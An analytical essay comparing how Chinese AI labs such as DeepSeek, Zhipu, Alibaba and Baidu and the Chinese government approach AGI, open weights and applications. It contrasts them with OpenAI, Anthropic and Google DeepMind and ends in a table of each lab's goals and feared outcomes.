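In September 2025, The Wire China called the race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative" because China's strategy prioritizes long-term development. Kyle Chan made a similar case in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* in March 2026, writing that America is obsessed with AGI while China is racing to make AI efficient, get people to use it and build it into physical products.

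ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented the dispute in early 2025 as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer points to the Politburo's endorsement of general AI in 2023. The Skeptic answers that the industry ministry then listed AGI alongside the metaverse in a funding round, and asked for data centres with just 1,024 chips when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the better case on government policy, but that founders such as Liang and Yang Zhilin really dreamed of AGI. It said its verdict might change if the government or major investors began concentrating resources and speaking differently.

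Investors' support for DeepSeek has since grown more than the government's. In 2025 ChinaTalk cited an estimate that DeepSeek was worth between $1 billion and $10 billion. Its first outside funding round, in June 2026, valued it at about $54 billion before the new investment, according to Sinocism, though the state AI fund supplied only 2% of that round. Beijing's main AI programme still sets targets for adoption but not for AGI.

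The picture of a country content to spread AI widely fits the labs much less well. Yang has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang writes that "the giant wave has arrived, and the trend is irreversible", as translated in The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*, and counts anything short of the summit as failure. Eddie Wu of Alibaba, who now talks about superintelligence, had said by early 2025 that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of global GDP. A company that expects to sell a replacement for paid work is hoping for much more than a modest share of a competitive market.

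Liang's research plan is the strongest counter-evidence because he is also the main source for the alternative, spreading AI widely. DeepSeek builds each model mainly to speed up work on the next, which he called the fastest route to AGI. Amodei's argument for a lasting lead relies on the same mechanism, and OpenAI is pursuing it too. In December 2025, Transformer reported on a post in which OpenAI described research into building and releasing self-improving AI safely. After criticism, OpenAI added that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to control it.

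Leading American and Chinese labs both want AGI and expect AI to help build it. They differ more on how to use a lead. Amodei would use one to set terms for other countries, and no Chinese founder has publicly proposed anything similar. This proves little, because a founder in Beijing or Hangzhou who discussed how China should use a decisive advantage would be making foreign policy for the government.

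### Conviction or the position of a follower

A company that cannot win a decisive lead has good reason to argue that nobody should have one. ChinaTalk observes that it is in a follower's interest to hope the race is far from over. Openness also helps a follower by attracting developers who would otherwise choose the leader.

Companies have also changed their views as their positions changed. Robin Li of Baidu predicted in 2024 that closed models would win, then opened Baidu's models after DeepSeek overtook the company. Alibaba opened many Qwen models while it was building a following and now keeps its flagship closed. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but withheld those of its next, much more valuable model. OpenAI gave safety as one of its reasons, and DeepSeek gives it as the only reason for the strict conditions that begin when one of its models reaches the global frontier.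 Still, these cases suggest that labs find more reasons to keep their weights private as the weights become more valuable.

The chip shortage only partly explains Beijing's preference for applications. The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate says that Chinese companies would build huge clusters if they could get the chips. The Skeptic replies that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but scattered them across small and often idle data centres. Beijing also already preferred applications by 2017, five years before the American chip controls, so the shortage cannot have created that preference.

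Spreading AI looks like settled government policy. For most of the companies, open weights and low prices look like sensible tactics while they are behind. Liang seems the most likely to be acting on conviction. He objected to monopoly in 2023, before DeepSeek had a model to sell, and he says he could nearly double his income by doubling his prices. But DeepSeek has never been ahead, so nobody has seen what he would do with a lead. If one of its models passed the best American ones and DeepSeek still published the weights after its safety review, that would be much better evidence of conviction than anything he has told investors.

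### The labs compared

Cells marked "inferred" are based on a lab's conduct or on scattered remarks by its leaders. The other cells are based on statements about the specific point, some of them several years old.

| Lab | Goal | Who should hold the technology | Main feared outcome | Role of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AGI | Everyone, through open weights that pass a risk review | A few companies monopolising AI (inferred) | Partner in replacing American chips (inferred) |
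| Zhipu | AGI, then superintelligence | All humanity, through open weights | Superintelligence that people cannot keep aligned (inferred) | Source of laws and national aims that AI must serve |
| Moonshot AI | AGI, with no finish line | Anyone, though large resellers need permission | Fear bringing progress to a halt (inferred) | No clear statement |
| MiniMax | AGI through "Intelligence with Everyone" | Everyone | AI that only a few people can use (inferred) | No clear statement |
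| Alibaba | Superintelligence | Everyone as users, with five or six cloud platforms running it | No clear statement | Regulator (inferred) |
| Tencent | Better products and "Tech for Good" | A mixture of open and closed developers | Misuse for hacking and biological harm (inferred) | Regulator (inferred) |
| ByteDance | The upper limit of intelligence | ByteDance, for its strongest models (inferred) | No clear statement | Regulator (inferred) |
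| Baidu | Useful applications (2024) | Whoever will build on its models (inferred) | Models that nobody uses (inferred) | Regulator (inferred) |
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits all of humanity | Everyone as users, with OpenAI keeping its best weights (inferred) | AGI that harms people or concentrates power (inferred) | Supporter of American labs against China (inferred) |
| Anthropic | Advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit | Democracies first, then countries that accept their terms | Loss of control, or an autocracy in the lead (inferred) | Leader of a coalition that denies rivals chips |
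| Google DeepMind | Responsible AI that benefits humanity | The people who understand it best (inferred) | A race that leaves too little time for safety (inferred) | Partner in international research |
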